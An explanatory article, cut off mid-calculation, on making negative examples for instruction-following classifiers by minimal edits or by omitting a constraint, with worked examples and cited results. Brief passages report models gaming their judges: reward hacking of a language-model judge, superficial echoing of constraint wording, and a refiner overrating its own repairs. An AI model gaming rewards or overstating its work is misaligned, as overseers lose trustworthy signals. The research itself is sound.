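# Making failing responses to train instruction-following classifiers: minimal edits and omitted constraints

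## Classifiers that judge instruction following, and why they need failing examples

Instructions to a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, often include requirements beyond the topic, such as a length limit, a phrase to include or a tone. An instruction-following classifier is a second, usually smaller model that estimates whether a response meets such a requirement. Developers use these classifiers to evaluate and train language models.

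A classifier learns from labelled examples of success and failure, and good examples of failure are harder to obtain. Developers mainly produce them by editing a good response until it breaks one requirement, or by generating a response from a prompt that omits that requirement. Nobody appears to have tested the two methods against each other, so any comparison relies on indirect evidence.

### Constraints

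A constraint is one checkable requirement in an instruction. Take a building manager who wants a notice that the water will be off on Tuesday, and who sets four constraints:

- c1: at most 60 words
- c2: include the phone number 555-0142
- c3: do not use the word "unfortunately"
- c4: a friendly tone

The first three are hard constraints, which means code can check them, for example by counting the words or searching for the number. The fourth is a soft constraint, because deciding whether a notice is friendly requires judging its meaning or style.

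Programs check hard constraints well, but not perfectly. *Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule checker with human experts and measured 96% precision, but the checker still missed about a fifth of the failing responses. No such program exists for soft constraints. One option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to judge them. This is flexible, but the verdicts depend on which model is the judge. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), swapping one judge for another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of models hardly changed. Judges can also be slow. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier for soft constraints that ran more than 100 times faster than the large judge it was compared with, but agreed somewhat less with human rankings.

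### Three forms of classifier

A response-level classifier takes a constraint c and a whole response o, and returns f(o, c), the estimated probability that o satisfies c. For c4, this probability should be near 1 for a warm notice and near 0 for a curt one.

Each training example has a label y. It is 1 for a positive, whose response satisfies the constraint, and 0 for a negative, whose response is supposed to fail it. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, here the binary cross-entropy:

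L = −[ y · log f(o, c) + (1 − y) · log(1 − f(o, c)) ]

Only the first term counts for a positive, and only the second for a negative, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the example is a positive and 2.30 if it is a negative. Training needs negatives because a classifier trained only on positives could bring its loss to zero by returning 1 for everything, without learning anything about the constraint.

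A token-level relevance classifier answers a different question. It returns a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in the response, and the score estimates how far that token bears on whether the constraint is met or broken. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a training system built around such a classifier. If a notice began "Unfortunately, the water will be off", the first word should score high under c3 and the rest low. A high score does not by itself signal a failure. Under c2, the digits of 555-0142 should score high in a notice that correctly includes them, so the verdict on the response has to come from a program or a judge. The loss is the same cross-entropy, averaged over the T tokens of the response:

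L = −(1/T) · Σₜ [ yₜ · log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) · log(1 − pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the score of token t, and yₜ is 1 if the token is relevant and 0 if it is not. "Negative" still describes the whole response, so a negative response can contain many relevant tokens.

The third form is a reward model trained on pairs. It takes an instruction x and a response o and returns a score s(x, o), which can be any number. Each training example holds a preferred response o⁺ and a rejected response o⁻, and the rejected one plays the part of the negative. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts the difference between the scores into a probability that o⁺ is the better response:

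P(o⁺ beats o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(x, o⁺) − s(x, o⁻)]))

The loss is −log P(o⁺ beats o⁻). It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss, so the model learns to rank responses but not a fixed threshold above which a response satisfies a constraint.

When a prompt sets several constraints, it is not always obvious which of two responses is better. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of judge models, keeps a pair only if the preferred response does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. A fully compliant water notice and a copy that lacks only the phone number would qualify. A notice without the number and an 80-word notice with it would not, because each meets a constraint that the other fails.

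Evidence comparing the first and third forms is limited. Ren and colleagues had people rank groups of responses by how many constraints each response met, then measured how well two 7-billion-parameter models reproduced the order. On Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, their response-level classifier scored 0.63 with four constraints and 0.61 with five. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scored 0.59 and 0.49. Each setting had only 50 groups, so the smaller gap, with four constraints, may be due to chance.

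### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training writes several responses to one instruction, each response gets a reward, and the update makes responses with higher rewards more likely. Ren and colleagues check each hard constraint with a program, score each soft one with their classifier, and use the average as the reward. Suppose one water notice meets c1, c2 and c3 and gets 0.6 for tone. Its reward is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.9. A second notice leaves out the phone number but gets 0.8 for tone, so its reward is 0.7. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If these two notices were the whole group, the first would get +1 and the second −1. Zeng and colleagues use a stricter reward of 1 if every constraint holds and 0 otherwise.

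A classifier that supplies the training reward will reinforce any failures it misses. Zeng and colleagues simulated this kind of error by setting the reward to 1 at random, regardless of the response. The trained model did no worse at error rates up to 10%, but its performance fell at higher rates. They also trained one model only on soft constraints, with a language model as judge, and another only on hard constraints. The model trained on soft constraints earned about 4% more reward during training but did about 2% worse in testing, which suggests that it had found responses the judge wrongly accepted.

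### Why natural failures are not enough

The obvious source of negatives is natural failures, where a model breaks a constraint even though the prompt stated it. These failures are still common in demanding settings. Frontier models score close to the maximum on IFEval, an older test of code-checkable constraints, but the best of the 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested satisfied every constraint on only 48.4% of their multi-turn, code-checked tasks.

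But failure rates vary widely by type of constraint. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 types of code-checked constraint, singly and in combinations of up to 12. When a prompt had just one constraint, the models avoided a forbidden word or included mandatory words 98% of the time, but correctly stated the text's own word count only 22% of the time. Both c2 and c3 are among the easy types. At a 2% failure rate, a developer would have to generate about 50,000 responses to get 1,000 natural failures of c3.

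Sampling the same prompt again helps only a little. Vasileva drew five responses per prompt from three models and counted a success if any of the five met every constraint. The gain was about two-fifths of what independent draws would have produced, because the models tended to repeat the same failure. So a prompt that a model handles badly will yield many negative examples, but perhaps no positive one to pair with them.

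A developer could add constraints to make failure more likely, but the failing responses would often break several at once. With eight constraints in the prompt, the models Vasileva tested met each one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time, so the average failing response broke about five. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro also refused to answer about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed. A refusal lacks the phone number, but it lacks the rest of the notice too, so a classifier can learn little from it about c2 in particular.

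Code can label hard constraints with almost no effort, so most of the labelling work goes into soft ones. Wen and colleagues collected 6,011 responses to instructions with 5.38 constraints on average, or roughly 32,000 separate verdicts. Twenty-two students judged the constraints that no script could decide, with two students judging each response and a third person making spot checks. Initial agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Of all the verdicts, 74.6% were "followed", so only about a quarter of the labels were negative. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), another test of judges, reports that borderline cases stayed difficult to label even after human validation.

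Language models can label responses more cheaply, but they have been weakest at catching failures. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Qwen-3-32B caught only 20.9% of the responses that failed soft constraints when it judged all the constraints together, and 54.7% when it judged them one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 74.5% when judging one at a time. A training set labelled this way would mislabel many failures as positives, though these are 2025 models and newer ones may well do better.

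### Two ways of making a negative

Both of the usual methods avoid the labelling step, because the way a developer produces the response supplies the label.

In the first method, a language model rewrites a compliant response as little as possible so that it breaks one chosen constraint. The result, called an edited negative, should keep the content, style and length of the original.

In the second method, a developer removes one constraint from the prompt and has a model respond to the rest. The response, called an omission negative, will probably fail the constraint because the prompt didn't include it.

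*Rubrics to Tokens* combines the two methods, while Ren and colleagues build their negatives by withholding. Three invented notices show the difference for c2, the phone number. This one satisfies all four constraints, in 46 words:

> Hi neighbours! The water will be off on Tuesday while we replace a valve. Please fill a jug or two the night before. If you have any questions, call us on 555-0142. Thank you for your patience!

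An edited negative for c2 needs only a small cut:

> Hi neighbours! The water will be off on Tuesday while we replace a valve, so please fill a jug or two the night before. If you have any questions, we're happy to help by phone. Thank you for your patience!

The edit removes only the words "on 555-0142". Changing one digit of the number would also have broken c2.

For an omission negative, the model receives the request with c1, c3 and c4 but without c2, and starts afresh:

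> Hello everyone! This is a reminder that there will be no water on Tuesday because our plumbers are working on the main pipe. It's a good idea to keep some bottles of water in the fridge for tea and cooking. Everything should be running again by the evening. Thanks for bearing with us!

This notice meets the other three constraints and omits the number, as intended. It also has a different greeting and reason for the work, uses 53 words instead of 46, and doesn't invite the reader to call.

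## Rewriting a good response so that it breaks one constraint

An edited negative should differ from the compliant original in little besides the failure, so that a classifier has few other differences to use in telling them apart.

### The procedure and its prompt

The work takes four steps:

1. Choose a compliant response, o, and one constraint, c, to break.
2. Instruct a language model to make the smallest change to o that breaks c.
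3. Check, with a program or a judge, that the result, o′, fails c and still meets the other constraints.
4. Store o as a positive for c and o′ as a negative. For a reward model, store them as a pair, with o preferred and o′ rejected.

The edited response can also be a positive example for the constraints it still meets. A water notice missing only its phone number is a negative example for c2 but a positive one for c1, c3 and c4.

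GPT-5.2 carried out the second step in *Rubrics to Tokens*, using a prompt given in the paper's appendix. The model receives a question, one criterion and a response that follows the criterion. It must break "this single rule" with "MINIMAL edits", keep the content, style and length as close to the original as possible, and return only the rewritten text.

These instructions remove clues that could let a classifier identify negatives without checking the constraint, such as negatives usually being shorter than positives or ending with a note about the edit.

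But the prompt suits some constraints better than others. The instruction to keep the length conflicts with exceeding a word limit, and the instruction to keep the style conflicts with breaking a tone constraint. The prompt also has no separate place for the other constraints, so unless the question mentions them, the editing model can preserve them only by leaving text unchanged.

### What counts as minimal

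The ideal edit solves a small optimization problem. Let V(o, c) be 1 if response o satisfies constraint c and 0 if it doesn't, and let d(o, o′) be the distance between two texts. The task is then to

minimise d(o, o′), subject to V(o′, c) = 0 and V(o′, c*) = 1 for every other constraint c*.

A common choice for d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

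Take a new water notice, which meets all four constraints in 53 words:

> Hi everyone! We're replacing a valve on Tuesday, so the water will be off from nine until noon. Please fill a jug or two on Monday night. If you need help carrying water upstairs, or have any questions, call us on 555-0142. We're sorry for the trouble, and thank you for your patience!

Each constraint calls for a different kind of edit:

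| Constraint to break | Edit | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| c1: at most 60 words | Add "Hot and cold taps will both run dry." | 61 words |
| c2: include 555-0142 | Delete "on 555-0142" | 51 words |
| c3: no "unfortunately" | Insert "unfortunately" before "be off" | 54 words |
| c4: friendly tone | Change all five sentences | 47 words |

The edits for c2 and c3 are small whatever the original, but the size of the edit for c1 depends on the original's length. This notice needs eight more words to break c1, while a 30-word notice would need 31 more, which would more than double its length. A developer who wants small edits should therefore pick originals close to the limit.

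Breaking c4 takes changes throughout:

> Residents: we are replacing a valve on Tuesday. The water will be off from nine until noon. Fill a jug or two on Monday night. Anyone who cannot carry water upstairs, or still has questions, must call 555-0142. Complaints will not bring the water back any sooner.

A smaller edit might have been enough. The last sentence alone would make the notice unfriendly to some readers, but others might forgive it after a cheerful opening. There is no exact point at which a response fails a tone constraint, so an editing model has to change more than the minimum to produce a clear violation.

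Edit distance alone is also a poor guide to which edits are useful. The extra sentence for c1 adds 37 characters, counting the space before it. Eight spaces inserted inside existing words would raise the word count just as much and add only eight characters, but no classifier needs to learn about notices with words split that way.

### Edits without a language model

For many hard constraints, a script can edit the response by deleting the phone number, changing a digit, inserting the forbidden word or turning capitals into lower case. The resulting negative is almost certain to fail the constraint, and making it takes almost no compute. But a script can't do much about c4, and it can easily produce an ungrammatical sentence.

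*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came close to this approach in two small experiments, which tested what happens when the two responses in a pair differ in more than the failure. In the first, a model had to write a story with a given opening sentence and a given closing sentence. The researchers paired a story that lacked one of these sentences with either the same story plus the missing sentence or a different story that had both. In the second, the model had to write a letter a set number of times, such as twelve a's, and could use capitals or lower case. The failing answer was in lower case, and the correct answer was in either lower case or capitals.

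They trained a model on each kind of pair with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. The closely matched pairs worked better in both tasks. Training on pairs with different stories made the model worse. Pairs that mixed lower case with capitals quickly taught the model to write capitals, which the task didn't require, and improved its counting less.

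Capitals were a shortcut in this experiment, a feature that separates positives from negatives in the training data but isn't the violation itself. The models were learning to write rather than classify, but a classifier would have learned the same shortcut from these pairs.

### Edits that supply token labels

When an edit inserts or replaces words, comparing the edited response with the original shows exactly where the failure is. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used this in *TLDR* to label individual tokens without human annotators. Their model predicts whether each token in an image caption, or in an answer to a question about an image, matches the image.

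For captions, the researchers started with more than 120,000 pairs of an image and a description. They gave Llama-3.1-70B only the text and had it make a minimal edit to introduce one of eight types of error, such as a wrong colour, count or position. They then used a second prompt to check that the new caption wasn't just a paraphrase and contained the intended type of error, and discarded edits that failed. Some were bound to fail, because the model can't misquote writing in a picture that contains no writing.

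The labels then came from comparing the two captions. Every token of the original caption received a 1, for correct, and tokens in the edited caption that differed from the original received a 0. In the water notice for c3, "unfortunately" would get a 0 and every other token a 1.

The same comparison would flag nothing in the notice without a phone number, because every remaining word also appears in the original. Labels from this comparison therefore suit insertions and replacements, but not deletions. They also mark only errors, whereas a token-level relevance classifier must also recognise the relevant tokens in compliant responses.

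Fu and colleagues trained one set of models on the token labels and another on a single label per response. They tested both on edited captions:

| Model | Whole responses judged correctly |
|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B, token labels | 83.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B, one label per response | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, token labels | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, one label per response | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 52.9% |

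Without training, GPT-4o was little better at spotting the edits than guessing, which would score 50%. The token labels helped the trained models a little. Their accuracy on single tokens was close to 99%, but labeling every token correct would have scored over 95%. Average precision on the wrong tokens is a stricter measure, which reaches 100 when every wrong token ranks above every correct one. The two token-level models scored only 41.3 and 45.7 on it.

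All these results come from tests on the same kind of edits that the models trained on. Human annotators also checked captions that three other models had written for 100 images, and found a sentence-level false-negative rate between 8.7% and 10.5%. That check was small and focused on one type of error, so it gives only a rough idea of how well the training carried over to natural mistakes. The token marks helped people correct captions faster, in 33 seconds on average instead of 111.

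This work first appeared in October 2024. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a detector that marks the tokens where a language model has made something up, and suggests that the approach could also supply token-level rewards.

### Making a response worse on named aspects

A rewrite doesn't have to be small. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) started with a prompt and one response, and decided in advance whether the second should be better or worse. To get a worse one, they gave a language model the first response and a list of quality aspects. For question answering, these were relevance and coherence, factual accuracy, and completeness. The model chose a few aspects and wrote a response that was worse on them. They then trained a reward model on the pairs.

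The researchers wanted the second response to be clearly distinct from the first, so a pair could differ in wording and in several kinds of quality at once. An edited negative instead stays close to the original response and breaks one constraint.

They measured how often a reward model correctly predicted which of two responses human raters had preferred. With Gemini-Nano-1 as the reward model, accuracy on question answering was 63.7% after training on human-rated pairs alone and 68.0% after training on a mixture of human-rated and synthetic pairs. The larger Gemini-Nano-2 gained less, from 67.6% to 68.4%. Training on synthetic pairs alone generally worked less well than training on human-rated pairs alone. In a pilot study, a mixture with seven synthetic pairs for every human-rated one lowered performance.

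When the prompt mentioned only good and bad responses, without naming aspects, accuracy on question answering fell back to 63.7%, so the synthetic pairs no longer helped. In another variation, the researchers used an existing reference answer as the preferred response and generated only a worse counterpart. This raised accuracy from 68.0% to 68.8% on question answering and from 77.3% to 79.3% on summaries, but lowered it slightly on a third dataset. A developer who already has good responses may therefore need to generate only the bad ones, provided the prompt specifies what should be wrong with them.

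When a language model compared the two generated responses in each pair, it disagreed with the intended ranking about a quarter of the time. The rate was under 5% for an older method that uses separate prompts to write a good response and a bad one. Shen and colleagues think the older method did better because it changes only one aspect at a time, which would also support breaking one constraint at a time. Removing the doubtful pairs made little difference, though. It raised accuracy on question answering from 67.4% to 68.0%.

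These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. By 2026, the prompt in *Rubrics to Tokens* made a much narrower request.

### Repairing a failing response

Editing can also go the other way, turning a response that failed naturally into a compliant one. The original is then the negative example and the edited version is the positive. This avoids having to invent failures, but it requires real ones, which are rare for easy constraints like c2 and c3.

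In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts. GPT-4-turbo revised each answer as little as possible to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. Each revision was then paired as the preferred response with the original as the rejected one. For comparison, they also built pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answer from scratch.

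They then trained Llama on the pairs and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, where it had scored 41.45% before this training. With their own training objective, the revised pairs raised its best score by 7.65 points, while the pairs with fresh answers lowered it by 1.7 points. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred text in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how closely the two texts in each pair matched.

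Closely matched pairs weren't enough by themselves, however. When the researchers switched to DPO, the revised pairs raised the best score by only 0.55 points, while pairs of Llama's own answers, which GPT-4-turbo had merely ranked, raised it by 4 points.

Cheng and colleagues applied repairs to instruction following. One model wrote responses to prompts with several constraints. A second model, the refiner, judged them and tried to repair the failures without changing much else. A single attempt often failed, so the refiner wrote several repairs, judged each one, and kept revising those that still failed until it accepted one. The researchers then paired the original failure with the accepted repair for DPO.

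After three rounds of this, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 77.9 to 81.8 on IFEval, averaged over four ways of scoring. GPT-4-Turbo scored 81.3, so this was a strong result for a small model in 2024. Without the repaired pairs, the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint was 2.6 percentage points lower under strict scoring.

The refiner is the part of this system most like a classifier, because it judges whether a response follows its instruction. Its training data included successive repairs of the same response, which were often nearly alike but had opposite labels. On LLMBar, a test of such judgments, its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 68.3% over the three rounds. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the similar examples made it more robust. But LLMBar has only 419 items, so the improvement may be due to chance.

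Both projects mainly used their pairs to train the model that writes the responses. *Rubrics to Tokens* later used small edits in the other direction, to train a classifier.

### Where the procedure breaks

Sometimes the edit leaves the constraint intact. Suppose a model tries to break c4 by deleting "Hi everyone!" from the 53-word notice. The notice is still friendly because it apologises and thanks the reader, but the training set labels it a failure. A classifier that correctly gave the notice a 0.95 probability of satisfying c4 would have a loss of 3.00 instead of 0.05, and training would push it towards the wrong answer.

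The closest figure we have to a success rate is for repairs. GPT-4o judged that 79% of the refiner's final repairs worked on a test set of 200 failing responses. The refiner's own figure was 90.5%, which is a good reason not to let a model grade its own edits. Failed edits should be less common now, because breaking a constraint is usually easier than meeting one and current models are far stronger. The description of the training data in *Rubrics to Tokens* doesn't include a success rate for GPT-5.2's edits.

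An edit can also break a second constraint. In a notice of exactly 60 words, inserting "unfortunately" violates the word limit too. The label for c3 is still correct, but if this happens often, the classifier can learn to use excess length as a shortcut for detecting the forbidden word. Tone edits can also break other constraints. A model that makes a notice curt may cut the sentence with the phone number.

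A rewrite can change much more than the failure requires. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked for minimal revisions, but the average Levenshtein distance between an answer and its revision was 1,108 characters, not much less than the 1,258 between pairs of separate answers from Llama. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table and then added a remark about the city as a culinary capital. Improving an answer overall probably takes more changes than breaking a single rule, but even a simple violation can come with unnecessary changes. *Rubrics to Tokens* includes a pair of responses for the constraint that a response must start with "My Answer:". The failing version drops "My" from the opening and also from a later heading, "My Conclusion:", which the constraint doesn't cover. The paper doesn't say whether its rewriting prompt produced this pair.

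Other edits produce failures that models would rarely make. A model that neglects c2 will probably leave out the phone number rather than get one digit wrong. One of the eight error types that Fu and colleagues used turns "a soldier" into "a soldier has no sword in hand", but captioning models probably don't often mention what a picture lacks. A classifier could learn to catch such errors, do well on a test made of similar edits, and still miss ordinary failures.

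Finally, the editing model can leave its own style in the responses it edits. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, GPT-5.2 wrote the edits, while Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 wrote many of the original responses. If GPT-5.2 tends to tidy punctuation or prefers certain phrases, those habits will be more common among the negatives, and a classifier can use them as a shortcut. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observe that training on pairs will "exploit any difference between winning and losing outputs". With repairs, the editor's habits end up in the positives instead. The risk grows with the size of the edit. Inserting one word leaves little room for style, but breaking c4 means reworking every sentence.

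## Withholding one constraint when the response is generated

An editing model can leave patterns in its negatives that a classifier could use to identify them. Omission negatives avoid this problem because the same model can write both the negatives and the positives, with only the prompt changed. But the developer has less control over the result, because an editing model is instructed to violate the constraint, while a model that never received the constraint may satisfy it anyway.

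### The procedure

The basic version takes three steps:

1. Take a task with several constraints and choose one of them, c.
2. Remove c from the prompt, have a model respond to the rest, and store the response as a negative for c.
3. Have the same model respond to the full prompt, and store that response as a positive for c.

During training, the classifier receives the constraint and one of the responses, but not the prompt used to generate that response. For c2, it would get "include the phone number 555-0142" and a notice the model wrote from a prompt without that line.

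The label records whether the prompt contained the constraint, and the developer assumes that the response satisfies the constraint if and only if the prompt contained it. However, a response labelled negative may satisfy the constraint by accident, and a response labelled positive may violate it. Labelling the responses after generation, as in *Rubrics to Tokens*, avoids the assumption but brings back the work of checking each one.

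### Adding constraints one at a time

Ren and colleagues get more examples out of each response by adding the constraints in sequence. Let o₀ be the response to the bare task, and let oₖ be the response when the prompt contains the first k constraints. Then oₖ is a positive for constraint cₖ, and oₖ₋₁, which the model wrote without cₖ, is a negative for it. For the water notice, the chain looks like this:

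| Response | Constraints in the prompt | Positive for | Negative for |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₀ | none | – | c1 |
| o₁ | c1 | c1 | c2 |
| o₂ | c1, c2 | c2 | c3 |
| o₃ | c1, c2, c3 | c3 | c4 |
| o₄ | c1, c2, c3, c4 | c4 | – |

The loss for a chain of n constraints is the usual binary cross-entropy, with one positive and one negative per constraint:

L = −Σₖ [ log f(oₖ, cₖ) + log(1 − f(oₖ₋₁, cₖ)) ]

The chain gets eight examples from five responses, where separate pairs would need eight responses. It also weakens some shortcuts, because the middle responses, o₁ to o₃, each appear once as a positive and once as a negative, so their text alone doesn't predict the label. For example, if notices get longer as the prompt does, a classifier trained on separate pairs could learn that long notices pass and short ones fail. In the chain, o₂ has the same length when it passes c2 and when it fails c3.

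A classifier that ignored the constraint could get at most five of the eight examples right. It could classify both ends correctly, because o₀ is always a negative and o₄ always a positive, but only half of the other six.

The protection is weaker in practice because Ren and colleagues use the classifier only for soft constraints. In the water notice, only c4 is soft, so only o₃ and o₄ would be useful, each with a single label. About 62% of the constraints in their five-constraint prompts are soft. If soft and hard constraints came in random order and only the soft ones produced training examples, about 38% of the middle responses would appear with both labels.

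Reusing responses also doesn't remove shortcuts that depend on both the constraint and the response. Ren and colleagues give a positive and a negative for a constraint that asks for a time limit in a role-play about two characters, Kathy and Sue. The positive has 102 words and the negative has 43. Most of the extra words lay out a week of events, as the constraint asked. But the positive also offers to "introduce a time constraint for the role-play", which nearly repeats the constraint, while the negative contains neither "time" nor "role-play". A classifier could learn to pass any response that echoes the constraint's wording. This shortcut would work for both labels of a middle response, because the response would echo the constraint it is a positive for and not the one it is a negative for.

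Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, studied this kind of echo in writing tasks. In their example, a model might meet a demand for a happy ending by adding a sentence that says the ending is happy. In their tests, GPT-5 Mini satisfied 89.7% of the constraints that a language model had derived from a single news article. When they summarised the responses to a quarter of their length, only 48.4% of the constraints still held. Summarising also removes some legitimate detail, so not all of the drop comes from superficial compliance.

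### How reliable the labels are

Ren and colleagues started from 3,000 tasks. GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one being trained, wrote up to five constraints for each task. The model being trained wrote the responses, and GPT-4o did not label them. Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned classifiers with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters on 14,058 examples.

To check the data, three computer science students ranked the responses o₁ to o₅ for each of 50 instructions with five constraints, according to how well each response satisfied the constraints. Their ranking almost always matched the order in which the constraints were added to the prompt. Kendall's tau was 0.94, which means that the students reversed about 3 in 100 pairs of responses. Position consistency, which measures agreement on relative positions, was 97%.

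This is good evidence that later responses satisfy the instruction better overall, but it doesn't show that any single label is right. Suppose o₃ and o₄ are both friendly water notices, so the label "fails c4" on o₃ is wrong. The students were told to break near-ties in favour of the response that satisfied the constraints more clearly. They would probably put o₄ first, because its prompt asked for friendliness, so the wrong label would not lower tau. If all five responses satisfied every constraint, each slightly more clearly than the one before, tau would be 1 even though every negative had the wrong label.

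*Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) stated that oₖ₋₁ does not satisfy cₖ. The 2026 version claims only that oₖ satisfies cₖ better than oₖ₋₁ does, which is what the rankings support. But the loss is unchanged and still treats every oₖ₋₁ as a failure.

As a more direct check, Ren and colleagues labelled the training data by hand and trained another classifier on it, holding out a tenth of the data for testing. That classifier got 86.1% right, compared with 85.3% for the original. The difference is 11 of about 1,400 test examples and may be due to chance.

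So label errors seem to have done little harm here. But the paper does not state whether the test labels were manual or automatic. If they were automatic, a classifier could score well by detecting whether the prompt had contained the constraint, even if it often misjudged whether the response satisfied it.

### Using the classifier as a reward

Besides the Bradley–Terry model, Ren and colleagues compared their classifier with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and IF-Verifier-7B, a smaller model trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts. On the human rankings with four constraints, Kendall's tau was 0.63 for the classifier, 0.78 for QwQ-32B when it judged one constraint at a time, and 0.59 for IF-Verifier-7B. With five constraints, QwQ-32B scored 0.75, and the classifier and IF-Verifier-7B both scored 0.61.

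They then used each as a reward to train R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The times below are for scoring one group of responses with five constraints, and the last three columns give the trained model's benchmark scores:

| Reward model | Seconds per group | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| Classifier trained on omission negatives | 0.3 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |
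| Bradley–Terry model | 0.4 | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 7.4 | 69.1 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 37.1 | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, all constraints together | 35.7 | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |

The classifier beat the other 7-billion-parameter reward models on all three benchmarks. QwQ-32B did even better when it judged constraints separately, but it was far slower. Training with the Bradley–Terry model made the FollowBench score slightly worse than before.

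The approach also helped other models. Across eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, training with both the classifier and the code checks raised CFBench scores by 2 to 9 points and FollowBench scores by 1.7 to 7.4. IFEval scores rose too, but IFEval contains only constraints that code can check, so those gains may come more from the code checks than from the classifier.

In one experiment, Ren and colleagues removed the code checks, the other source of reward, and let the classifier score every constraint. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still improved on its starting point, by 5.8 points on IFEval, 4.0 on CFBench and 5.0 on FollowBench. On Collie, a test of formally specified constraints such as word counts, its score fell from 25.2 to 20.1. A classifier trained on omission negatives can evidently provide a useful reward by itself, but not for every kind of constraint.

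*Beyond the Trade-off* also tests using a yes-or-no verdict as the reward instead of the classifier's probability. This lowered the trained model's score from 71.7 to 69.9 on IFEval and from 49.1 to 47.1 on FollowBench. A probability can distinguish a warm notice from a merely polite one when both would get a yes.

These experiments show that omission negatives can train a useful classifier. None of them varied the source of the negatives, so they don't show how well edited negatives would have worked instead.

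### Dropping several constraints at once

In *MuSC*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used omission to train the response-writing model directly, without a classifier. A language model split each instruction into its constraints, deleted 30% of them at random, and rewrote the rest as a new prompt. It never deleted the first constraint, which usually sets the task. Each training pair used the response to the full prompt as the preferred response and the response to the reduced prompt as the rejected one. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO and weighted each token based on how the model's uncertainty differed between the two prompts.

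Three principles guided the design:

- **Negativity:** the rejected response should break part of the instruction.
- **Consistency:** the rejected response should be something the model could plausibly write itself.
- **Contrastiveness:** the two responses should be reasonably close in edit distance.

Omission easily achieves consistency, because the model writes the rejected response itself. It is less certain to produce a violation or to keep the two responses otherwise similar. Huang and colleagues argue that the reduced prompt ensures a violation, but the model may satisfy the omitted constraint by accident. They discarded pairs with identical responses, which catches only the most obvious cases. Two responses that a model writes separately can also differ in many ways. The two water notices, for example, gave different reasons for the work.

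The preferred response can also fail. In the paper's example, the instruction asks for a poem about the night that doesn't refer to the moon or stars. The preferred poem begins with "Moonlight", and the rejected one mentions stars.

The training still helped. On CFBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct satisfied every constraint in 24% of prompts before training and in 30% to 32% afterwards, depending on where the instructions came from. Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 36% to between 42% and 44%. Some of the gain came from the token weights, since Llama reached only 28% to 30% without them. A rival method, in which the model wrote several responses to the full prompt and judged them itself in detail, reached 28% to 29%. The omission pairs alone therefore did about as well as self-judged pairs, without requiring any judging.

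In an appendix, Huang and colleagues compared dropping constraints with two other ways of corrupting the instruction, negating constraints and substituting unrelated ones. These are the shares of CFBench prompts on which the trained models satisfied every constraint:

| Change to the instruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24% | 36% |
| Drop constraints | 34% | 43% |
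| Negate constraints | 28% | 37% |
| Substitute constraints | 28% | 39% |

Dropping a constraint worked best for both models. Huang and colleagues think the other changes produced rejected responses too far from the preferred ones. But the gaps are only 4 to 6 points, and chance could explain part of them, since what appears to be the same Llama setup scores 30% rather than 34% in the main results.

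They also varied the share of dropped constraints from 10% to 50%. CFBench scores rose and then fell slightly, while scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, dropped considerably at the higher shares.

Dropping several constraints suits a method that only needs one response to be worse than another, but is less suitable for a classifier that judges constraints separately. With ten constraints, the rejected response would be generated without three of them, and the pair wouldn't show which of the three made it worse.

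### What accidental compliance does to a classifier

A short calculation shows how much harm accidental compliance can do. Let a be the probability that a response satisfies the constraint when the prompt omits it, and b the probability when the prompt includes it. With N omission negatives and N positives, the training set contains:

- compliant responses, of which bN have the label 1 and aN have the label 0
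- violating responses, of which (1 − b)N have the label 1 and (1 − a)N have the label 0

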